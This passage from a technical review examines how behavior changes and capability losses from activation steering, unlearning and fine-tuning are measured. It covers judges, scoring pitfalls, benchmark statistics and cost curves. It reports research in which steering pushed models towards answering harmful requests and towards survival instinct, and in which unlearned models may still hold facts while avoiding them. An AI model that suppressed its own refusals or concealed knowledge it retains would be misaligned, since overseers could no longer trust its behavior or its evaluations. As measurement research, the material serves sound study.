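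Which mathematical model applies depends partly on the capability test. Training minimizes the error in predicting ordinary text, so a trained language model should be near an optimum for that task. It may not be near an optimum for school arithmetic, so arithmetic can improve as a side effect of a change in behavior, as it did when Chen and colleagues trained a few attention heads to reduce sycophancy.

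Young reports no experiments but connects the theory to earlier findings, for example that projecting safety updates away from capability directions kept losses on most benchmarks below 1%. Young calls these connections retrospective and doesn't count them as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them. Young proposes measuring the angles before alignment training and then checking whether they predict which tasks get worse. Neither this test nor the one Young proposes for a theorem on model size has been done.

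### Steering and next-token probabilities

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyze a simplified language model that is exactly at its optimum, meaning it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The model has one adjustable vector for each context and a linear map from that vector to the logits. They define each concept as a set of tokens and steer the model with the usual contrastive vector, computed from contexts with and without the target concept.

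Steering in this model reweights the next-token probabilities. If $p(z)$ is the original probability of token $z$, then at strength $r$ the new probability is proportional to

$$p(z)\,e^{\,r M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the token after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ exceeds the current average over all tokens. Since steering keeps raising that average, most tokens rise, reach a peak and then decline. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than the others, which leaves a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the text still varied. Beyond it, nearly all the probability goes to the few tokens with the highest $M$.

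For small strengths, the average prediction error on the training text (the cross-entropy) rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r^2 \times \text{the average variance of } M$$

where the variance is over next tokens in a given context. There is no linear term because the model started at its optimum. In this setting the rise is also exactly the average KL divergence of the steered model from the original. Take a context with two equally likely tokens, one with $M = 1$ and the other with $M = -1$. At a strength of 1 the error rises by 0.43, close to the 0.5 that the formula gives, but at a strength of 3 it rises by 2.31 and the formula gives 4.5. The square law holds only near zero.

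Real transformers rescale the activations before the last step, so a very large steering vector dominates the rescaled activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach values that don't depend on the prompt. As a result, the error levels off.

They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion. On a million tokens of web text, the error was U-shaped near zero and flat at large strengths in every model. The U shape alone isn't a severe test, because almost any smooth curve looks quadratic near its minimum. A harder test would check whether the variance of $M$ predicts how steep the U is in a real model. The theorem also accounts for a quadratic rise that von Rütte and colleagues reported in 2024, but only after the fact.

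The prediction that the target concept's frequency rises along an S-shaped curve held less often, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues call it "more often true than false". Some failures came from the measurement. One model steered towards "evil" showed an early spike largely because the language model that judged its outputs counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the spike.

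Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance, which is true in their setting, where performance means how accurately the model predicts text like its training data. A model steered towards joy will predict gloomy text less accurately, so some of the rise in error is the behavioral change the developer wanted, not a capability cost.

### Leaving the familiar region of activations

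The other 2026 account, *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), locates the damage inside the network. It assumes that the activations for ordinary inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible activations. Training has prepared the later layers to process activations from that region. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so a large enough dose takes it out of the region, and the later layers no longer process it reliably.

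They represent this reliability by a factor that is highest at some dose $r_0$ and declines with distance from it:

$$D(r) = \left(1 + \frac{(r-r_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

The constants differ for positive and negative doses. On a log-odds scale, the disposition is $D(r)$ times a linear function of $r$, plus a constant. Capability is $D(r)$ times a constant, plus another constant, assuming the steering direction has no component along the capability direction. At small doses, $D$ is close to 1, so the disposition changes linearly and capability hardly changes. At larger doses, $D$ falls and both degrade. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to low-rank adapters and other weight changes, which also add something to the activations.

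The test of the equations used two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and questions that each had two prepared answers, one that showed the trait and one that didn't. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measured the disposition. Their combined probability measured capability, which is a rather narrow test, since a model that began to phrase equally good answers differently would also score lower. Most of the fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation. This is only limited support for the equations, because the disposition curve has up to nine adjustable constants, which would make it easy to match any smooth curve that rises, bends and flattens.

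A better test used constants fitted on one set of questions to predict the results on another. For steering vectors, the capability curves explained at least 96% of the variation in 17 of 18 cases and 37% in the other. The disposition curves carried over less reliably. For some weight changes, the predictions had larger errors than guessing the average every time, although some of these test sets had only eight questions per concept. Xu and colleagues also found that capability sometimes rose slightly at small doses, so a cost curve can begin below zero.

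Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the activations were from the manifold in any of these tests. The distance is an assumption of their model, and good fits show only that a quantity with this dose-dependence would explain the data. They used their analysis to design a training method, SPLIT, which keeps both prepared answers likely while widening the gap between them. On Gemma, SPLIT's steering vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined rating of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for a simple difference of means. But the training objective does not include the manifold either, so the method's success is weak evidence that leaving the manifold causes the damage.

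Both 2026 accounts predict a capability loss that starts slowly, accelerates and levels off, so measuring more such curves won't distinguish between them. They differ on what a different path through activation space could achieve. If the damage comes from leaving the familiar region of that space, an intervention that stays inside it should do less harm for the same change in behavior.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a more direct test, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" If the activations for the seven days lie on a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where no day's activations lie. The experimenters fitted a curved surface to the activations and steered along it. The outputs moved smoothly from one day to the next and resembled the model's ordinary outputs,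 while straight-line steering produced outputs far from the model's normal ones. Days of the week have an obvious order for the path to follow, but sycophancy may not, which could make it much harder to find a path that stays in the familiar region.

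## Measuring how much behavior changed

A researcher has to measure a behavior as a number to plot it on the horizontal axis of a cost curve. The common measures use different units, and some can show a large gain when the target behavior has hardly changed.

### Fixed answers, free text and judges

The cheapest method gives the model a question with two prepared answers, one that shows the behavior and one that shows its opposite. Raj takes the logits $z^+$ and $z^-$ of the two answers, computes

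$$\pi = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+} + e^{z^-}}$$

and averages over questions. A gain of one percentage point means that one point of probability, on average, has moved from the opposite answer to the behavior. This score picks up changes too small to alter the model's choice. It ignores everything else the model might say, however, so it would be the same whether the two answers had 99% of the total probability between them or 1%.

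The average can also hide questions on which an intervention backfires. A mean gain of 10 points could be 10 points on every question, or 30 on half of them and −10 on the rest. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the effect of steering varied widely across inputs for every behavior tested, and that steering moved behavior in the wrong direction on some inputs. Part of the variation arose because models were easier to steer towards a particular answer position or token. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from seven types of prompt and found that steering had a positive effect on average but often had the opposite effect on single examples.

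A behavior change measured with multiple-choice questions may not carry over to the text a model writes. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered a chat model to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept changes to itself. When they asked it to authorize a more formal tone and offered two options, it chose to authorize the change. When they removed the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization. Raj also found that multiple-choice gains carried over unevenly to free text.

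A researcher can instead let the model write freely and count the replies that show the behavior. A one-point increase then means one more reply in a hundred shows it, which is close to what users would notice. But a single reply per prompt can be misleading. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but at the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have chosen the car now. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words, so the steering had an effect that the single reply didn't show.

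To detect a topic such as weddings, researchers have counted words like "bride" and "honeymoon", but sycophancy has no characteristic words, so they usually ask another language model to judge it. Some judges give a yes-or-no label and others a grade. Raj's judge used a scale from 0 to 4, with a separate rubric for each behavior. The step from 0 to 1 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4, and a one-point rise in refusal isn't comparable to a one-point rise in hallucination. Raj didn't check the judge's grades against human ones.

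Judges can disagree widely about the same answers. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models defer to a user's beliefs stored from earlier conversations, and used three language models to judge the answers. On one set of answers from the small model Phi-3.5 Mini, one judge labelled 6.67% sycophantic and another 35.30%. Some of the disagreement came from judging errors. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, labelled 11.6% of answers to factual questions both correct and sycophantic, including one that rightly explained that camels' humps mainly store fat. The curves had largely the same shape with every judge, so measured changes are more trustworthy than absolute levels. But even the measured effect of one mild dose of steering was 2.0, 5.4 or 6.0 points, depending on the judge.

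### Percentage points, log-odds and the achievable range

Two gains with the same number of percentage points can still be very different changes. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the share of the achievable range is the gain divided by the distance from the starting score to the ceiling, here 100%. Take three invented interventions on three different behaviors:

| Intervention | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of achievable range |
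|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 20 | 0.85 | 40% |
| B | 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.70 | 80% |
| C | 2% | 10% | 8 | 1.70 | 8% |

A improved much more than B in percentage points, but B improved more in log-odds and in the share of remaining failures removed. B and C improved equally in percentage points and log-odds, although B removed most of its remaining failures and C left nearly all of them.

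Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many replies will change. Log-odds are closer to a measure of how strongly an intervention acts on the model's outputs, because adding a fixed amount to the difference between two logits changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability. The unit also affects the shape of the cost curve. The lower bound on behavior that Wolf and colleagues derived is S-shaped in probability but a straight line in log-odds. However, log-odds exaggerate changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is a change of 2.3 in log-odds, larger than any in the table, though few users would notice it. Log-odds are also undefined when a measured rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

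The share of the achievable range is probably the best of the three measures for comparing behaviors, but someone has to decide what is achievable. An ideal model would still change its answer when the user is right, so the target for sycophancy isn't zero changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models against social bias and got effectiveness scores below 20%. They suggest that the models may have had little bias left to remove, or that steering works poorly on subtle behaviors. If the first explanation is right, a small gain would be a large share of what was possible. Readers can calculate all three measures if a study reports the scores before and after the intervention, not just the difference.

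### Why dose is not gain

A steering coefficient describes what the researcher added to the model, and the same coefficient can have very different effects. Sharma and colleagues scaled every steering vector to a length of 1, so their coefficient is the length of the added vector. On a test of 60 questions, a coefficient of 2.5 around layer 20 raised sycophancy by 21 points in Mistral 7B, while Qwen 2.5 7B needed a coefficient of 28 for a rise of 18 points. At a coefficient of 6, almost all of Mistral's output was broken text, while Qwen's output was intact. The layer mattered just as much. At a coefficient of 28, all of Qwen's answers were unusable when the vector was added around layer 16, but none were unusable when it was added around layer 20.

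One reason is that the residual stream itself differs in size between layers and between models. A vector of length 6 is half the size of a stream of length 12, but only a twentieth of the size of a stream of length 120. Raj therefore reports the ratio

$$\eta = \frac{\|\alpha v\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|}$$

where $\alpha v$ is the added vector and $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|$ is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer.

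This ratio makes doses comparable, but equal doses can have different effects depending on where in the network they are applied. Raj held $\eta$ at 0.20, steered one behavior and measured the change in another. The change averaged about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the network and between 0.6 and 1.6 at the six other depths tested. The vector's direction matters even more. Across 109 steering settings, the learned vectors increased their target behavior by an average of 12.4 points, while random vectors of the same length produced almost no increase.

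KL divergence from the original model is another candidate for a common dose, since it measures how far the outputs moved. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the divergence rose from 0.019 to 0.303 as the coefficient rose from 10 to 40. Quadrupling the coefficient thus multiplied the divergence by about sixteen, which fits the square law for small doses. Matched random vectors gave 0.011 and 0.181, more than half as much, so a large divergence can come from a vector that has nothing to do with the behavior. Similarly, Raj adjusted random vectors to cause the same divergence on unrelated prompts as the learned ones, and they still had almost no effect on the target behavior.

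### Broken text

A model that only repeats one word gives no sycophantic answers, so a careless count would record its sycophancy as completely cured. Sharma and colleagues therefore screen for degenerate answers before any judge sees them. The screen flags an answer if it is empty or shorter than 20 characters, if one token or short phrase dominates it, or if it is long but has very little variety of words. The length rule suits their test because the prompts ask for a recommendation with an explanation. They leave flagged answers out of the sycophancy rate and base no claim on a setting where the screen flags more than 20% of answers. If it flags at least 80% in every version of the test, they report that the model has crashed.

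The screen prevented at least one false success. Steering Llama 3.1 8B away from sycophancy at layers 18 to 24 appeared to work, but the model had mostly stopped giving good answers of any kind. Between 5% and 47% of its answers were degenerate, and only 3% to 15% were correct.

Leaving out the flagged answers can distort the rate. Suppose the screen removes 15% of the answers and 30% of the remainder are sycophantic. The overall rate would be 25.5% if none of the removed answers would otherwise have been sycophantic, and 40.5% if all of them would have been. Sharma and colleagues fixed a 20% threshold in advance as a reporting rule, but they acknowledge that the surviving answers may be a biased sample even below it. Their screen also lets through text that is coherent but unfinished. Phi-3.5 Mini passed it at coefficients of 20 and above, even though 87–92% of its answers hit the length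 limit, so the judges read them cut short.

### Suppressing the wrong outputs

A measured gain can also be false when the text is fluent. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered language models away from social stereotypes. In models that had only been pretrained, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This difference was not visible in the aggregate scores. The researchers define an intervention's fidelity as the degree to which it affects a model as intended. They hypothesize that fine-tuning makes activations vary less evenly across directions, which entangles unrelated behaviors and makes steering less precise.

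The scoring of StereoSet, a widely used test of social bias, illustrates how an aggregate can go wrong. As *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes it, each item offers a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical one and an irrelevant one, such as "soft", "determined" and "fish". A combined score rewards the model for avoiding irrelevant options and for having no preference between the other two. In a simplified version, let $m$ be the percentage of choices that are relevant and $s$ the percentage of those that are stereotypical. The score is then

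$$m \times \frac{\min(s,\,100-s)}{50}$$

Suppose a model picks the stereotype 48% of the time, the anti-stereotype 32% and the irrelevant word 20%. Its score is 80 × 0.8, or 64. After steering, it picks them 57%, 38% and 5% of the time, and its score is 95 × 0.8, or 76. The score rises 12 points, but the model still prefers the stereotype by 60 to 40 and now picks it more often. Reporting the three percentages separately would show this.

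For other behaviors, Pres and colleagues also measure separately how much an intervention raises the likelihood of responses that show the behavior and how much it lowers the likelihood of responses that show the opposite. They looked at the quarter of myopic responses that had been least likely before steering and the quarter of farsighted ones that had been most likely. Their myopia vector lowered the likelihood of the myopic group by 0.02 and the farsighted group by 0.05 on a rescaled logarithmic scale. A score based only on the gap between the groups would show a gain, even though the myopic responses had become less likely.

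### Hitting the target with side effects

An intervention can also produce the intended change along with others that nobody asked for. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate the two kinds of error. They asked models to rewrite texts and scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which makes every text a point in a four-dimensional space. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the requested result and $\hat z$ the actual one. The steering error $e = z^* - \hat z$ has a part $e_\parallel$ along the requested change and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it, and

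$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|e_\parallel\|}{\|z^* - z_0\|}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\|e_\perp\|}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$$

Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and nothing else to change, but the model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and orthogonality is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Measuring only reading difficulty would show three-quarters of the requested change but not the larger shift in formality.

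Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models tested, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. Larger models were better at moving the right distance, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in Llama 3.1 70B, but side effects hardly diminished. Choosing the best of many attempts reduced the error, so the models could produce better rewrites than they usually did. These experiments used prompts and reinforcement learning, not activation steering, though the same split applies to any intervention with a measurable target. Orthogonality is a proportion, so it can be high even when the model barely changes the text, and it is best read alongside the total movement.

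Siu and colleagues summarize side effects on other safety-related behaviors as a root-mean-square change across datasets. They call this entanglement, but it measures the effects of one intervention, and other interventions might have different effects. It also doesn't show how the changes are spread across datasets or whether they are improvements. A 20-point shift on one of sixteen datasets, with no change on the rest, gives the same value, 5, as a 5-point shift on all sixteen.

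### No longer saying and no longer knowing

Unlearning studies often measure the gain as the fall in accuracy on questions about the forget set, so one point means one more wrong answer per hundred questions. A successful intervention should lower accuracy only to about 25% on four-option questions, because a model that had never seen the data would still guess right about that often. A score well below chance suggests that the model still has the answer and is avoiding it. Points aren't comparable across forget sets, because some facts are easier to guess or to infer from other knowledge.

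A wrong answer or a refusal may mean only that the model has become less likely to output a fact. Many unlearning methods lower the probability of particular text, and a model can meet that objective by avoiding the wording while still storing the fact.

Paraphrased questions help tell the two apart. Suppose the forget set includes the question "In which town was the painter born?" A tester could ask where the painter's life began, ask which painter came from that town, or pose a problem that requires the birthplace as an intermediate step. The paraphrases must be absent from the unlearning data, and the original model must be able to answer them. If accuracy falls by 60 points on the original questions (from 90% to 30%) but by only 10 points on the paraphrases (from 85% to 75%), most of the knowledge is still accessible.

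If a model reliably answers paraphrased questions correctly, it still has the information. Failure on all of them is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because the model may have learned to recognize the topic and evade it however the question is phrased.

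## Measuring what capability was lost

The vertical axis of a cost curve shows a capability score, which researchers usually take from a standard benchmark. The common benchmarks are sensitive to different kinds of damage, so an intervention can lower the score on one benchmark but not on another.

### Exams, written solutions and perplexity

On a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the model only has to rank the correct option above the others. If an intervention makes the model less confident but leaves the correct option slightly ahead, the score stays the same. In some of these tests, the model generates no text. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, Raj compared the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of each ending.

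An intervention can sharply lower a model's score on written mathematics while barely changing its score on multiple choice. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, and a mistake at any step can spoil the answer. Suppose an intervention lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 95%. Accuracy on one-step questions falls by 3 points. On ten-step problems, if mistakes are independent and the model never corrects one, accuracy falls from 82% to 60%. Steering also affects many more tokens in a long solution than in a one-letter answer. However, a low score on written answers is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached the length limit or put the answer in an unexpected form.

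Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity needs no answer format and is measured over thousands of tokens, so it picks up small changes. In Raj's tests, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average under interventions chosen to preserve scores on three multiple-choice tests. It is hard to say what that rise means for a user, because perplexity averages over all tokens and most of them don't depend on any particular skill. Suppose one token in a hundred requires arithmetic, and the model's probability for those tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.05. This severe loss of arithmetic would raise perplexity by only 2.3%. A slight change of tone that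 affected every token could easily raise it more.

Some researchers instead compute the perplexity of the steered model's text under the unsteered model. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, did this for a method that rotates activations to a chosen angle in a two-dimensional plane. High perplexity tended to accompany incoherent text, but low perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is good, because text that repeats a single phrase is also easy to predict. Perplexity also fell below its unsteered level as steering moved the models towards answering harmful requests, apparently because compliant answers were more predictable than refusals under the original models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 14.9 without steering to 1.8 at one angle.

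A language model can also judge coherence directly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, had GPT-4o-mini grade replies from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for relevance to the user's instruction. They pushed Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to bring particular concepts into its replies. The average scores fell as follows:

| Method | Fall in relevance | Fall in fluency |
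|---|---|---|
| Prompt that a language model wrote for the concept | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt that names the concept | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-of-means steering vector | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The methods changed the target behavior by different amounts, so the table doesn't rank them. But a test of fluency alone would have shown almost no side effects from the adapter or A-PSR.

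### A capability score is itself behavior

The fixed prompt reduced relevance as much as the adapter did. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't have erased anything. The model could still have given relevant replies, but bringing in the concept made its replies less relevant. Every capability test records what a model does, so a model steered to refuse, or to play a confused child, may fail an arithmetic test that it could otherwise pass.

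Removing a steering vector restores the score at once, so steering never destroys knowledge stored in the weights. It may still reduce what the model can do while the vector is active. If the vector disrupts the computation in later layers so that no prompt produces the right answer, that is a capability cost. If the later layers still compute the right answer but the model doesn't give it, only the disposition has changed, though the user still doesn't get the answer.

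After unlearning, editing or fine-tuning, there is no vector to remove, so researchers need other ways to find knowledge that a model has but isn't using. One way is to compare the probabilities of the possible answers. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time, gives the correct option 4% of the time, and gives one of three wrong options 1% of the time. Its score is close to zero, but it is right in 80% of the cases in which it answers, so it has probably kept most of the knowledge. However, a model may rank the right option first and still be unable to use the fact in a longer argument.

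Another way is to change the prompt. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose developers had continued training them on code or mathematics. These models seemed to have forgotten a lot when asked plain questions in a chat format. A coding model asked about a US president, for example, might reply with code that contained the answer. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt began with a few worked examples. The examples only taught the format, so the models must have already known those answers. Harmon and colleagues warn that worked examples are less suitable for tests of truthfulness or safety, where they would bias the behavior being tested.

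A researcher can also briefly retrain the model on similar questions about other facts. If the model then recovers facts that were not in the new training data, the retraining probably restored access to them, since it couldn't have taught them. This evidence is weaker for a skill such as arithmetic, because a little practice may teach the skill again. Comparing the model with one that never had the skill would help, since relearning a skill should be much faster than learning it for the first time.

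### Marking the same answers twice

The marking scheme alone can produce an apparent loss. Vu and Nguyen steered six models in 10° steps around the circle and ran several benchmarks at each step. Most scores held up, but the smallest Qwen model tested, with 3 billion parameters, scored lower between 160° and 280°. They marked the same GSM8K answers in two ways. The strict scheme accepted an answer only in a predefined format, while the flexible one took the last number in the reply. The strict scores were much lower because the model often reached the correct answer but didn't give it in the required format.

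A cost curve drawn from the strict scores would therefore overstate the loss of arithmetic ability. Format probably explains only part of the drop, since accuracy fell over the same angles on all the benchmarks. Vu and Nguyen suggest that other features lay in the plane of rotation and that small models are more prone to this.

Lenient marking makes mistakes too. If the right answer is 18 and the reply ends "she pays 18 dollars for 3 tickets", the flexible scheme extracts 3. Harmon and colleagues used a language model to extract answers after finding that simple pattern matching missed correct ones. This mainly made a few extreme results less extreme and left the overall trends unchanged. However, the extractor could see the correct answer, which may have made its extraction too lenient. Publishing both a strict and a lenient score takes almost no extra work, and the gap between them gives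 a rough estimate of how much of a loss comes from format.

### Questions lost and questions gained

Average accuracy can stay the same while the model changes a great deal. Let $F$ be the share of questions that the model answered correctly before the intervention and incorrectly after it, and let $G$ be the share that went the other way. The capability cost is the difference:

$$C = a(0) - a(d) = F - G$$

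Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both before and after an intervention. It may have given the same answers, or it may have lost 120 correct answers and gained 120 others. The measured capability loss is zero in both cases.

Harmon and colleagues counted these changes in nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after some stage of further training, on about 100 groups of questions. Guessing complicates the count. Two models that guess at random on four-option questions will produce an $F$ of 19% (¼ × ¾) although neither knows anything. The researchers therefore subtract the losses they would expect by chance. With $k$ options per question,

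$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a(0)}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-a(d)\bigr)$$

where the fraction estimates how many answers were lucky guesses before the change, and the other factor is the share of wrong answers afterwards. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and the model gains no new answers, $F$ is 10%. The chance term is 0.067 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

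The correction assumes that a model which doesn't know an answer picks an option at random, independently each time. A model that always chose C when unsure would make the same guess before and after, so the formula would subtract too much. The researchers also tried counting only losses that appeared in repeated runs with different random seeds, and found much the same pattern.

The researchers call forgetting of 10–20% moderate and anything below that low. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge. The same models gained substantially in mathematics, so an average over all subjects would have hidden part of the loss. For coding models, some categories that showed low forgetting by the ordinary drop in accuracy showed moderate forgetting by the researchers' count.

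Whether gains should offset losses depends on what the curve is for. A developer who wants a generally useful model may accept new correct answers in exchange for old ones. For measuring entanglement, the lost answers matter on their own, because the gains may have an unrelated cause such as better formatting. However, $F$ only counts behavior, and Harmon and colleagues say that it may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has.

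### How small a loss can a test detect?

Raj used 1,500 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag to select steering strengths, which sounds like a lot. If a model gets 65% of 1,500 questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{1500}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the 95% confidence interval is about 2.4 points either way. Testing both versions of the model on the same questions is more precise, because the questions on which they agree add very little noise. The standard error of the measured loss is then

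$$\sqrt{\frac{F + G - (F-G)^2}{n}}$$

for $n$ questions. Suppose steering turns 4% of the answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right. The measured loss is zero, with a standard error of 0.73 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

This intervention had a measured loss of zero, but it would still fail a one-point budget applied, like Raj's, to the pessimistic end of the interval. An intervention with no net loss on 1,500 questions passes only if fewer than about 4% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A researcher would need about 6,300 questions to give a harmless intervention that changes 8% of the answers an 80% chance of passing. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which is enough, but many other benchmarks are too small.

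When Raj rechecked the selected interventions on fresh questions, only 9 of 24 stayed within the one-point budget on all three protected tests, compared with 44 of 55 for the three-point budget. Some of the failures under the one-point budget may be real losses, but sampling error could explain many. An intervention that changed 2% of answers and did no net harm would pass one 1,500-question test 78% of the time and all three of three independent tests 48% of the time.

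*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which deals with models altered to reduce running costs, recommends an exact McNemar test instead of a comparison of mean accuracies. The test counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the altered model has no tendency to do worse, each of these questions is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Suppose a model loses 30 correct answers out of 1,500 and gains 15, a net loss of one percentage point. A result at least that lopsided would occur by chance 1.8% of the time. If the model loses 75 and gains 60, the net loss is the same, but the probability is 11%. A high probability doesn't show that the loss is zero, because there may have been too few questions to detect it.

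The benchmarks in *Angular Steering* have 100 questions each. If we treat those questions as a random sample, a score of 70% has a margin of about 9 points either way. A test of this size can reveal a collapse, but it can't show that steering lowers the score by less than a few points.

### Combining several tests

A mean over several benchmarks can hide a serious failure on one of them. Raj's budget avoids this because it applies to the worst result. That result was often on MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often on HellaSwag for the other three models, so neither benchmark could have replaced the other. But the worst of several noisy results tends to look bad even when nothing is wrong. If a change has no real effect on three benchmarks, each measured with a standard error of 0.73 points, the worst result will show an average loss of about 0.6 points.

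Yang and colleagues average eleven side effects with equal weight. This suits their purpose of comparing steering methods overall, but several of the side effects concern dispositions, such as social bias and unnecessary refusals, so the average is not a capability cost in the sense used here. They also found that the ranking of methods varied between measures, so the choice of weights can affect the overall ranking.

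As with behavioral gains, the significance of a loss in percentage points depends on the starting score. A fall from 80% to 77% is a relative loss of about 4%, while a fall from 30% to 27% is a relative loss of 10%. The difference is larger on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%. There, the stronger model has lost 3 of its 55 points above chance, and the weaker one has lost 3 of its 5. A fixed limit in percentage points is easy to understand, but it can let a weak model lose most of its above-chance performance.

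### Near and distant capabilities, and scores that rise

To find out whether an intervention is precise, researchers should test capabilities close to the target as well as distant ones. If the target is sycophancy, a near capability is changing an answer when the user offers a good argument. If a model has unlearned one dangerous topic in biology, the near capabilities are in the rest of biology. The overall MMLU score may barely change even when near capabilities are lost, since only a few of its questions are close to the target. A loss confined to near capabilities suggests that they share something with the target, or that the intervention was too broad. A similar loss across all capabilities looks more like general damage.

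The capabilities furthest from the training data sometimes suffer most. Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics or code had their largest losses in culture, liberal arts and general knowledge. Such training gives the model practice only in nearby skills. Giving instructions in another language can also test for distant losses. For 11 of the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues compared on Gemma-2-2B, relevance fell more when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than in English.

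Some interventions raise capability scores. Vu and Nguyen report that steered models often beat unsteered ones, although with only 100 questions per test, some of this could be luck. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target concept, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. General damage would lower scores when steering in either direction, so they take this as a sign that the concepts are entangled.

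The reversal is decent evidence that the steering direction is related to the score, but the direction may affect behavior rather than capability. For instance, a vector that made replies shorter could help a model finish its solutions within a length limit, and the reversed vector would do the opposite. Harmon and colleagues similarly attribute much of the improvement after training to better instruction-following, not new knowledge. A negative capability cost therefore needs the same checks as a positive one. If the unsteered model does just as well with a better prompt or more lenient marking, the intervention hasn't made it more capable.

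## Cost curves for activation steering

Researchers can easily measure a whole cost curve for steering by changing the coefficient and rerunning the tests. Raj did this for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopia and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The study is a single-author preprint and uses only one method, the contrastive steering described earlier, called contrastive activation addition (CAA).

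### Steering within a budget

Increasing and decreasing each behavior in each model gives 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose a layer and a coefficient on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on new questions. A case passes if steering moves the behavior in the intended direction and the loss stays within the budget on all three protected tests: MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions). Both conditions must hold at the less favorable end of a 95% confidence interval.

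| Budget | Cases with any steering selected | Cases that survived new questions | Survivors as a share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% |

The behavioral gains were stable. Across the budgets, the 109 different interventions selected gained an average of 12.5 points on the first set of questions and 12.4 on the second. Under the one-point budget, 23 of the 24 interventions still changed the behavior, but 15 exceeded the budget on at least one protected test. Sampling error could account for many of these failures. The procedure looks for the largest gain that just fits the budget, so it also favors coefficients that did well by chance the first time.

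Raising the budget from three points to five added only three survivors. This may be partly because there were few coefficients to choose from. In about a third of cases, a larger budget led to the same coefficient as the smaller one.

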